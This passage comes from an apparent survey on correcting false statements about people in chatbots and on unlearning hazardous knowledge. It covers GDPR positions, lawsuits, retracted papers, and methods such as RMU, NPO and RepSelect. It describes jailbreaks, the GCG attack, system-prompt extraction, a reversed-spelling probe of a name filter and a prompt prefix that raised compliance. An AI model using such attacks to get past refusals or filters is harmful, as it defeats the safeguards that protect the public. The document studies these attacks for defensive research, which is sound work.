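- **The training text contains it.** The model has learned a claim that somebody published, such as a result from a paper that its journal later retracted.
- **The model made it up.** It has learned little about the person and produces a plausible biography. Holmen's story probably arose this way, in which case there is no stored claim to delete.
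- **The model confused two people or events.** According to heise online, ChatGPT turned a former court reporter into a criminal by mixing him up with the cases he had covered.
- **The search went wrong.** The chatbot found a false page or misread an accurate one. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, allegedly cited Wikipedia for a life sentence that the Wikipedia article did not mention.

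Asking the same question many times with web search switched off helps distinguish these cases. A model that gives the same false answer each time has probably learned it, while one that names a different crime each time is probably guessing. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, recommends that developers keep a set of carefully chosen prompts for such checks. They can also ask the person complaining for the prompts that produced the falsehood.

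### What the provider can do

| Option | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter on the name | The chatbot stops when the name comes up | The weights, and the answers of other products that use the same model |
| Instruction in the system prompt | Answers in conversations that include the instruction | The weights, and answers in any product without the instruction |
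| Retrieval of current sources | The text from which the model answers | The weights, and the old answer whenever the search doesn't run or finds nothing |
| Further training | The weights | Possible traces of the old claim, and older copies of the model |
| Waiting for the next model | Possibly the whole answer | The falsehood until then, and its source unless somebody removes it from the training data |

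A system prompt is a poor place for many corrections of this kind. The model would have to process them in every conversation. A line such as "Holmen did not murder his sons" also repeats the accusation, and users could see it because they sometimes get chatbots to reveal their instructions.

Retrieval works best when reliable pages about the person exist. A search for a private individual may find nothing, and the chatbot must then reply that it has no information instead of guessing. If the falsehood comes from a document in the provider's own searchable store, the provider can delete or correct the document.

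Further training on documents about Holmen could make his position worse. Synthetic document finetuning would need thousands of texts about his real life, which would put more of a private man's data into the weights. The model might also learn the story from documents denying the murders, as models did from the labelled documents in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Training the model to say "I don't know" about people it has learned little about would suit him better and also protect others in his position.

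### Names that ChatGPT would not output

The best-documented remedy, and the crudest, is a filter that stops the chatbot from outputting certain names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error when it was about to output one of these names. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, lists six: Brian Hood, David Faber, David Mayer, Guido Scorza, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. OpenAI's API, through which other companies use its models, was unaffected, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT apps and the model could still produce the names through the API.

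Typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt could also end the chat, as 404 Media found with Mayer, Turley and Zittrain. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left failed too, which suggests the filter checked the output as well as the prompt.

ChatGPT falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor who was a whistleblower in a bribery case, had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue in 2023, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the claim. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that a reader noticed the block on his name about a month after the threat. Blocking his name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but also from explaining that he had exposed the bribery.

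A name filter also affects everyone who shares the name. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer the filter was meant for, and guesses ranged from a Rothschild heir to a dead professor. ZME Science reports that the name worked again less than a day after a fix was promised, while The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that the other names were still blocked. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by the Deccan Herald, thought fear of legal trouble over false statements might explain the blocks.

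CNIL advises against relying on a list of people who have complained if a general rule would work, such as detecting and masking personal details in any answer that doesn't need them. One reason is that a list changes the chatbot's outputs in a way that can reveal who is on it. In this case, users soon compiled the names and linked several of them to past complaints.

### What European law requires

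Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have their data corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right to have it erased in certain cases. A company normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. The dispute is whether these rights cover only a chatbot's outputs or also its model's weights.

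The national regulators act together through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) holds that personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if nobody designed the model to supply it. Regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. To count as anonymous, it must satisfy two conditions:

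- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident, is also insignificant.

The assessment must consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The opinion also lists output filters and techniques for removing or suppressing personal data after training as extra safeguards that may help a company justify using the data. It therefore does not require every provider to unlearn data on request.

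*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, makes the opposing case. A typical tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The Commissioner holds that the model stores only mathematical relations between such fragments, none of which refers to her. On this view, people can demand the correction or erasure of a chatbot's output, but not of anything in the model. The Danish authority also holds that models contain no personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that a model that has memorised personal data could itself count as personal data.

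The argument from fragments is weak because splitting a name into pieces doesn't stop the weights from linking those pieces, taken together, to a person's details. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes detected such links in small models. The EDPB also notes that information can relate to a person even when only software can read it.

The Commissioner's argument about effort is better. Under the law, a means of identification counts only if it is legal and reasonably practical, and confirming that an extracted detail came from the training data usually requires access to that data. But CNIL notes that large language models trained on public sources can generally provide information about people, especially public figures. Users can get this information by asking a question, without attacking the model.

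The Hamburg and CNIL positions often lead to the same result for someone who wants a false answer to stop, because both allow a demand to correct the output. They differ when a filter is the only remedy available. Under the Hamburg position, an effective filter can be enough. CNIL considers retraining on corrected data the most effective remedy. It treats a filter as a substitute where retraining would be disproportionate, or as a temporary measure until the next training run, and the filter must be hard to get around.

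CNIL decides what is proportionate by weighing the possible harm against the cost. A provider may in principle refuse to retrain a large model to remove a public figure's data. But if a model built for insurers reveals how much someone received for a claim, the provider must in principle offer a solution. CNIL counts a false accusation of a crime among the harms that can justify an objection. It also warns that if unlearning improves, providers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

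Invented statements are a further difficulty because they may not come from any data about the person. Jansen and Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that whether such a statement is personal data depends on how factual or fictional it appears. By that test, Holmen has a strong case, since the answer read like a news report and contained true details about him.

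### Complaints and lawsuits in late 2026

Holmen's complaint has produced no ruling. Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority in June 2025, according to noyb, and was still handling the case in October 2026, when Jansen and Meyerdierks wrote about it.

An earlier, much simpler complaint concerns a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner behind noyb. Schrems asked OpenAI to stop the chatbot from giving it. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI told him this was impossible, and according to heise online the company said it could only block certain prompts. noyb filed the complaint in Austria in April 2024, and it too passed to the Irish regulator. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending 19 months after filing.

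Other Europeans had complained before them. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the Polish regulator opened an investigation in 2023 after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about invented details in his biography, and that CNIL, the French regulator, received at least five complaints about ChatGPT.

A Munich court acted faster in a case about search summaries, holding Google liable in June 2026 for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). That matters because a search engine can otherwise argue that it only points to what others have published. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google contests the decision.

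In the United States, the main route is a defamation suit, which usually seeks damages and doesn't test whether the model has changed. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over statements its AI tools produced. On July 24, 2026, Google lost its attempt to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

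A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This is difficult when no person wrote the statement. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory for proving it, which relies on incriminating statements the chatbot allegedly made about what Google knew. Such evidence would be weak by itself, because the chatbot could have invented those statements just as it can invent facts about Starbuck.

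In the suit that mentions Wikipedia, James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews called him a prisoner serving a life sentence for the murders of three women. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed. Bot Mutiny reports that his amended complaint, filed on October 14, accuses Google of continuing to publish false claims until at least late September, long after he had told the company about them. The court has not decided whether these allegations are true. If Keene can prove them, Google will find it harder to argue that it didn't know the statements were false.

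### Retracted scientific papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes an official notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Unlike in Holmen's case, a correction already exists, but the paper may stay in the training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, an open collection of scientific texts for training language models, and found about 12,229 of them, or one in three.

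Deleting those papers would not remove all their claims. The same study randomly sampled 400 retracted papers and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of these, 53% were cited by at least one other work a year or more after the retraction. The researchers confirmed how the citing work used the retracted paper in only 24 cases. None of those 24 citing works mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. A model trained on such works can learn a retracted finding without being trained on the original paper.

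Chatbots have also done badly at warning users about suspect papers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes two tests from 2025. Thelwall and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 6,510 assessments of 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise suspect, and none mentioned the problem. Yao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok on 93 retracted articles about stem cells, and the chatbots drew on 84 of them in their answers.

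Despite these failures, the models may have learned something about the retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models directly about 161 high-profile articles, all retracted before October 2023. The models identified only 29, 25 and 19 as retracted. They often answered that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, so they had apparently checked the text they were given without using what they had learned in training. But their answers were not random, which suggests that they had learned about some of the retractions.

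Retrieval suits this problem well because retractions are publicly recorded. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so a chatbot that looked up every paper there before citing it would have caught almost 99% of them. This check is easier to keep up to date than thousands of edits, but it can't help when a chatbot states a retracted finding without naming a source.

*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for systems that cite their sources:

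R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim).

An answer that supports its claims with ten papers, one of them retracted, scores 0.9. Citing a retracted paper to warn about it does not lower the score. Retracted papers are rare in most fields, so a careless system can still score close to 1. The score is therefore informative mainly on subjects that are contested or prone to fraud.

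A journal may retract a paper because its data are unreliable, which does not prove that the finding is false. The model should then stop relying on the finding, but it should not assert the opposite without other evidence. It should still be able to report that the paper existed and why the journal withdrew it. Erasing everything about the paper would leave the model unable to warn users that it was retracted.

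### The objection to editing facts one at a time

Pinter and Elhadad argued in 2023 that nobody should treat language models as editable stores of knowledge, because the models are too unreliable and too hard to edit. According to a summary by Hase and colleagues, the pair recommend working on alternatives, such as updating the documents a model searches or continually training it on new material.

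False statements about people support this objection, because a chatbot can invent something about anyone, and an edit after each complaint protects only those who find out and complain. Making many edits can also damage the rest of the model. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds that nothing currently guarantees that an edit changes what a model has learned about a fact's meaning instead of creating a shortcut to the new answer. In one of its examples, an edit to Danielle Darrieux's native language fails when the question contains a negation, much like the edits Qin and colleagues tested.

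Hase and colleagues share many of these doubts but consider editing necessary. They argue that models have to keep up with a changing world and that developers should be able to control a model's individual beliefs. The alternatives do not entirely remove the need for editing. Pinter and Elhadad themselves recognise that retrieved documents may conflict with what a model has learned. The law also gives rights to individuals, so making a model more accurate on average does not satisfy someone about whom it still repeats a falsehood.

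The objection is strongest for invented biographies, where there may be no stored fact to edit and a model that answers "I don't know" would help far more people than an edit. It is weaker for a false claim that a model has learned firmly and gives consistently. If ChatGPT gave the same wrong birth date for Schrems every time, correcting it would be close to the task ROME and similar methods were designed for, with one subject, one relation and one correct answer. An edit might well fix the direct answer, but it could also change the model's answers to other questions about him, so OpenAI would have to check those before calling the record correct.

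## Removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model

A developer who wants to make a model useless to someone planning a biological attack has to remove thousands of facts and procedures that support one another, whereas correcting Schrems's date of birth only means changing the object of one triple. Nobody has a complete list of these facts and procedures, and there are no correct answers to replace them with.

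Unlearning methods work from examples. The developer collects a forget set of texts about the dangerous subject and a retain set of texts that represent everything else. Further training makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping it about as good on the retain set. Because the forget set is only a sample, a useful method must also remove related knowledge that the sample doesn't contain.

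### The case for removal and the case against it

Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that this is not enough, because a model that refuses still contains the hazardous knowledge. Users can extract it with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal training) or by finetuning the model through a company's service. If the knowledge has been removed, the model can't reveal it even when a jailbreak succeeds.

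To test this, they attacked Yi-34B using one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt with GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model start to comply. GCG overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours of computing. But two prompts are very little evidence, and the failure of one attack doesn't show that the knowledge has gone.

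The main argument against removal is that it hinders legitimate science. A model that retains its knowledge of virology can help a vaccine researcher and still refuse a request for a weapon, but a model that has lost that knowledge can't help either person. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning reduces a model's abilities and may hurt defenders as much as attackers in cybersecurity.

Suppressing hazardous knowledge may also be enough. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), suggests that data protection law may demand real removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may only require controlling the outputs. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor requests, block accounts and update its filters when someone finds a new jailbreak.

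Another objection is that attackers are held back by a lack of materials and equipment, not information. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people obtain them.

One proposed compromise is structured access, in which a company offers the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The company has to verify who those users are and what they intend. The arrangement works only while the company controls the weights, since everyone who downloads a model gets the same copy.

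Removal is most needed for models with downloadable weights, but also hardest to achieve, because anyone who downloads the weights can finetune the model. Li and colleagues found that finetuning restored the cybersecurity knowledge their method had removed.

### Measuring dangerous knowledge with WMDP

WMDP, the test behind several results above, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of over $200,000, after working out how a model might help at each stage of an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

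A public test of the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.

This makes WMDP a proxy, and removing the knowledge it tests may not remove the knowledge it leaves out. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy in biology, although the check covered only one model and one unlearning method.

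Choosing the right option on a multiple-choice test is much easier than planning and carrying out a long procedure, so a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. A low score may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that it can no longer process questions about the subject.

Li and colleagues measured chemical knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

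### Measuring forgetting with invented authors

WMDP has no ideal unlearned model to compare against, because retraining a large model without the dangerous texts is too expensive. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented facts. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. A tester finetunes a model on all 200 authors, then has it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. A second copy of the original model, finetuned only on the remaining authors, shows how the model should behave after unlearning.

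The comparison uses a truth ratio for each question:

truth ratio = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of the correct answer, reworded).

Each probability is an average per token, so long answers don't score lower just for being long. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one has 0.5, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.2, and the model has clearly learned the answer. A model that was never trained on text about the author should have a ratio nearer to 1. A ratio of 5 would be suspicious, because the model would be suppressing the correct answer, giving it only a fifth of the wrong answers' average probability.

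A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the copy that was never trained on the forgotten authors. The result, called forget quality, is close to 1 if the test finds no difference between them. A separate score, model utility, measures performance on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried unlearned the authors effectively. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for its own method when the model had to forget two authors. It also found that models unlearned with earlier methods mostly produced nonsense when asked about forgotten authors, whereas a model that had never learned about them would write a normal sentence.

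TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the standard test for unlearning in language models, is a poor guide to removing hazardous knowledge. A model learns TOFU's invented facts from a few texts in a short finetuning run, whereas it learns virology during pretraining, from a huge number of texts that connect the subject to the rest of biology. Success on TOFU may therefore overstate how well a method removes knowledge learned in pretraining.

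### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

The simplest method reverses training on the forget set and continues normal training on the retain set. It minimises

L = E_F[log p(y | x)] + λ E_R[−log p(y | x)].

- F is the forget set and R the retain set. E_F and E_R are averages over them.
- x is a question or the beginning of a text, and y is the answer or continuation.
- p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x.
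- λ sets how much weight the retain set gets.

The first term falls as the forgotten answers become less probable, and the second falls as the retained ones become more probable. Some versions replace the second term with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

The first term has no minimum, because log p falls without limit as p approaches 0. In ordinary training, the gradient on a token's score shrinks as the model learns to predict the token, but in gradient ascent it is proportional to 1 − p, so it is largest when the token is already almost impossible. Training therefore keeps changing weights that the model also uses for other things, and the model may eventually write nonsense on every topic.

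Li and colleagues saw this kind of damage with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. It lowered Zephyr's score on the biology questions only from 63.7% to 59.5%, but it cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.00. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also reports a large drop in utility on TOFU from gradient ascent with a retain term. Using a different forget loss prevented most of the drop, so the damage seems to come from the ascent itself.

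Negative preference optimization (NPO) gives the forget loss a minimum:

L_NPO = −(2/β) E_F[log σ(−β log(p / p₀))].

Again, p is the probability the model assigns to the forgotten answer, and p₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. Developers usually add a retain term, as before.

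If r = p / p₀, the loss simplifies to

L_NPO = (2/β) E_F[log(1 + rᵝ)],

which falls to 0 as r does. Compared with gradient ascent, each forgotten answer contributes 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ) times as much to the change in the weights. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was, and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. Training therefore largely stops working on answers that the model has already stopped giving.

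NPO delays the collapse but can still do a lot of damage. In tests by Diamant and colleagues, it caused a large fall in Zephyr's MMLU score. It can also remove less than gradient ascent, which *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found had a stronger effect on the targeted data.

Both methods specify only which outputs should become unlikely. Neither loss measures what the earlier layers encode, so training can succeed by changing how the model uses the knowledge, without removing it.

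### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP, acts on the activations instead of the outputs. It minimises

L = E_F‖m(t) − c u‖² + α E_R‖m(t) − m₀(t)‖².

- m(t) is the activation for token t in one chosen layer of the model, and m₀(t) is the original model's activation in the same place.
- u is a random direction of length 1, which stays the same throughout training.
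- c sets how large the new activations should be.
- α sets the weight of the retain set.
- ‖·‖² is the squared length of a list of numbers. The averages here run over the tokens in each text.

The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards c u, which carries no information the rest of the model can use. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. In Zephyr, Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7 and changed MLP weights only in that layer and the two before it. When the model processes a question about a dangerous topic, the later layers receive activations that are too large and point the wrong way, so they can't retrieve the answer.

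An earlier version of the method steered the model's activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that it worked because it made the activations larger and that the direction didn't matter, so they switched to a random direction.

The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would give about 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | All of MMLU | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
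| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 37.4 | 53.0 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 84.0 |
| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 22.3 | 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 34.3 | 58.0 |

RMU lowered scores on hazardous knowledge to near chance and lowered overall MMLU scores by at most two points. But in two of the three models it also erased knowledge of introductory virology, which a nursing student might need. One reason may be that the retain set was general Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computer science, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because training on such similar material restored some of the removed knowledge.

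RMU's results also vary between models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) rated models by multiplying a score for forgetting WMDP by a score for keeping MMLU, each adjusted for guessing. A perfect rating is 1. RMU raised Mistral-7B's rating from 0.28 to 0.40, but left Llama 3.1 8B at 0.29 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.30. The best value of α differed a lot between models, so poor settings may explain some of these failures.

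Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure the knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. On two small models, a newer method from *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) led to lower scores on hazardous knowledge than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores. It restricts the weight changes to directions that ordinary text hardly uses, much as AlphaEdit does.

### Imitating a model that doesn't know

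A model that writes gibberish whenever someone mentions a virus is awkward to use, and it also reveals what its developer removed. An alternative is to train the model to write what an ignorant model would write. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call such objectives distribution-based, because they replace the model's predictions for the next token with a chosen set of probabilities, q:

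L = E_F[KL(q ‖ p)] + λ × (retain loss).

The difficulty is obtaining q, since no ignorant copy of the model exists. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) builds it from the original model. It compares the predictions that the model makes when the prompt presents the text as the work of an expert and when it presents it as the work of a novice:

q(w | x) ∝ p₀(w | x) × [p₀(w | x, novice) / p₀(w | x, expert)]^η.

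Here w is a possible next token, p₀ is the original model's probability, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The sign ∝ means the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives a technical term a probability of 0.3, which rises to 0.4 with the expert prompt and falls to 0.1 with the novice prompt. With η = 1, the term's new value is 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.075 before rescaling. Common words, which experts and novices use equally often, keep roughly the same values.

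ELM finetunes the model with LoRA to match q on the forget set. Besides the retain loss, ELM uses a term that keeps the model's output fluent when a prompt is about the erased subject.

The weakness is that q is only the original model's imitation of a novice. A novice also lacks the field's harmless expert knowledge, so ELM is likely to remove that too. This fits the heavy loss of safe boundary knowledge that Diamant and colleagues found after using ELM.

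### Replacing the knowledge with falsehoods

A developer can also train the model to give a plausible wrong answer, y′, to each question in the forget set:

L = E_F[−log p(y′ | x)] + λ × (retain loss).

This is ordinary finetuning, so it avoids the instability of gradient ascent. A related method, Who's Harry Potter, swaps the names in a text for unrelated ones and trains the model towards the predictions it makes for the altered text. Those predictions contain general knowledge about stories but nothing specific to Harry Potter. Qiu and colleagues describe a later version that uses several substitutes for each name.

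Training of this kind makes the new answer more probable than the old one, but the old association can remain in the model, as it can after a ROME edit. Maini and colleagues note that later tests still found knowledge about Harry Potter in the model that was meant to forget it. The unlearning runs by Luo and colleagues also used replacement facts and often left the old knowledge in place.

The falsehoods are themselves a risk on hazardous subjects, because a student or a safety officer may act on a wrong answer about a pathogen and can't tell that the developer planted it. Training a model on falsehoods also risks the emergent misalignment that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found. An honest "I don't know" avoids these problems, but it makes it easier to tell that the developer removed something.

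### Less compliance, almost the same knowledge

Some methods change what a model will write much more than the knowledge stored in it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes an unusually clear example, a method called OBU. OBU is designed to protect the harmless knowledge closest to the dangerous material. It uses 2,076 pairs of questions, each with a hazardous request and a legitimate one from the same field.

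OBU first records the activations for the legitimate requests and finds the main directions that they use. If the columns of V are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the matrix

P = I − VVᵀ

removes them from any activation. The method then runs gradient ascent on hazardous texts, with a limit on how far the loss can fall, but passes every activation through P before it reaches the new weights. As in AlphaEdit, the change then has no effect along the protected directions, though it can still affect the small part of a real activation that lies outside them. Ronchetti changed only attention weights, in the last quarter of the layers.

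Qwen3.5-4B's rate of compliance with open-ended hazardous requests fell from 17.92% to 1.54%, but its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The model could still pick the right answer about as often as before, so the drop in compliance alone doesn't show that it had lost the knowledge.

Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing, and a comparison between models supports this. Qwen already refused most hazardous requests before the change, whereas SmolLM3-3B complied with 98.8% of them before and nearly all of them afterwards. The method apparently strengthens refusals that a model has already learned.

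In one model, Granite-4.2-3B, OBU did reduce the WMDP score, from 38.4% to 28.1%. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%, so it lost much of its general knowledge too. It still complied with 99.8% of the legitimate requests, but that figure counts answers whether or not they are correct, so it can't show that harmless expertise survived.

For a hosted chatbot, the fall in compliance is useful even if the knowledge remains. It offers less protection against someone who can narrow a problem to a few possibilities and ask the model to choose. Compliance also rose to 15.8% when the prompt began with an example of a legitimate question and its answer. Ronchetti compared OBU with the original models and with a version that omits P, but not with RMU or NPO, so it is unclear whether OBU is better than either.

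### Changing the less obvious directions

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) offer an explanation for why most unlearning is both harmful and easy to undo. They collected a model's activations on the forget set and ranked directions by how much the activations varied along each. In biology, the directions with the most variation represented broad ideas such as "virus" and very common words such as "the". In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on harmless text.

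The researchers then found that existing unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their weight changes into the top 50 of the directions they analysed, as did an attacker who finetuned the model on similar material. These methods therefore damage what the model needs to process harmless text, and they make their changes where later finetuning will most easily reverse them.

RepSelect avoids the top directions. It computes the gradient that would make the forget set less probable, and shrinks the parts of it that lie along them. For an activation a that contributes to the gradient, the formula is

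a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min / λᵢ)(a · vᵢ)vᵢ.

The vᵢ are the 512 most prominent directions, λᵢ measures how prominent each one is, and λ_min is the smallest of these values. If a direction is ten times as prominent as the least prominent of the 512, the method keeps only a tenth of the activation's component along it. It does the same to the error signals, which are the other factor in the gradient, then changes the weights in a single step.

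The researchers compared RepSelect with five methods, including RMU and NPO, on three models and five datasets. For a fair comparison, they stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by the same small amount. They then finetuned each model on separate material of the same kind as the forget set and measured how probable the unwanted answers were. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the reduction in probability that remained after finetuning was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best other method. MMLU scores stayed within 1 to 2% of the original.

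These multiples can make modest reductions look large. Under the strict limit on side effects, RMU and NPO had hardly any effect on biology in Llama, so even a moderate reduction would be many times larger. On a dataset about animal abuse, the surviving reduction with RepSelect was only about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, so a 50-token answer would be 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, as probable as before. However, that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can express the same harmful idea in many others.

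### Whether knowledge and behaviour need different methods

Developers often want to remove unwanted behavior as well as hazardous knowledge, but the same method may not work for both. Atil and colleagues adapted RMU to compare the directions of activations but not their size, and used it on hazardous knowledge. The same objective reduced toxic language by only 2% to 3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6% to 24%.

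They trained linear probes to recognise toxic text at different layers, and found that the direction representing toxicity changed considerably from one layer to the next. An objective aimed at one layer therefore misses much of it. Their toxicity loss covers nine layers:

L = E_F[Σᵢ (mᵢ · dᵢ)²].

Here mᵢ is the last token's activation in layer i, and dᵢ is the probe's direction in that layer. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles, so the probe can't detect toxicity in the activation. A retain term again preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text.

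The adapted objective for knowledge was unreliable. It got the best rating on three of the four models but 0.00 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the toxicity results depend on an automatic classifier.

RepSelect is a partial counterexample, because Sondej and colleagues used the same basic method to remove facts and behaviours such as flattery, and it beat the other methods on both. Before computing the change, they briefly finetune the model on the forget set with a temporary LoRA adapter, to bring out whatever they want to remove. Omitting this step made no difference on WMDP, but it lost 14% to 66% of the benefit on the two behaviours and on facts about real people. The dividing line may therefore depend on how readily the model shows what the developer wants to remove, as well as on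 whether the target is knowledge or behaviour.

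## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

RMU, NPO and the other unlearning methods lower a model's score on questions about the removed subject, but either erasure or suppression can cause a low score. Researchers have therefore developed other ways to test for the knowledge. The table lists six, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | If the knowledge turns up | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
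| Direct questions | The unlearning failed | The model doesn't give these answers to these questions |
| Rewordings and other languages | The change depends on the wording or the language | The change covers the variants that the tester tried |
| Many samples per question | The model can still produce the answer, if only rarely | The leak rate is probably below a limit set by the number of tries |
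| Readings of internal layers | The activations still encode the answer | This kind of reader can't find it there |
| Numerical compression of the weights | The weights still hold the knowledge | The change survives this kind of compression |
| Relearning | The weights still hold facts that the tester did not teach again | This amount of retraining doesn't bring the facts back |

In every row, a leak is more conclusive than a clean result, provided the answer is hard to guess. The order is approximate, because a model can pass a strong test and fail a weaker one.

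### Direct questions, rewordings and other languages

Direct questions test only the facts they cover, and tests often include few questions. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter books. They used software to extract facts from the texts as triples, and found 24,763 in the news and 41,123 in the books. They estimated that MUSE's 100 questions on each covered 0.8% of the news facts and 7.1% of the book facts.

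About a third of the extracted facts also appeared in the retain set, so a model should still know them. Counting them as leaks raised one measure of leakage from 19.7% to 26.1%, which makes unlearning look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues removed the overlapping facts and generated about 180,000 questions from the rest. These questions exposed thousands of facts the model still remembered that the original questions had missed.

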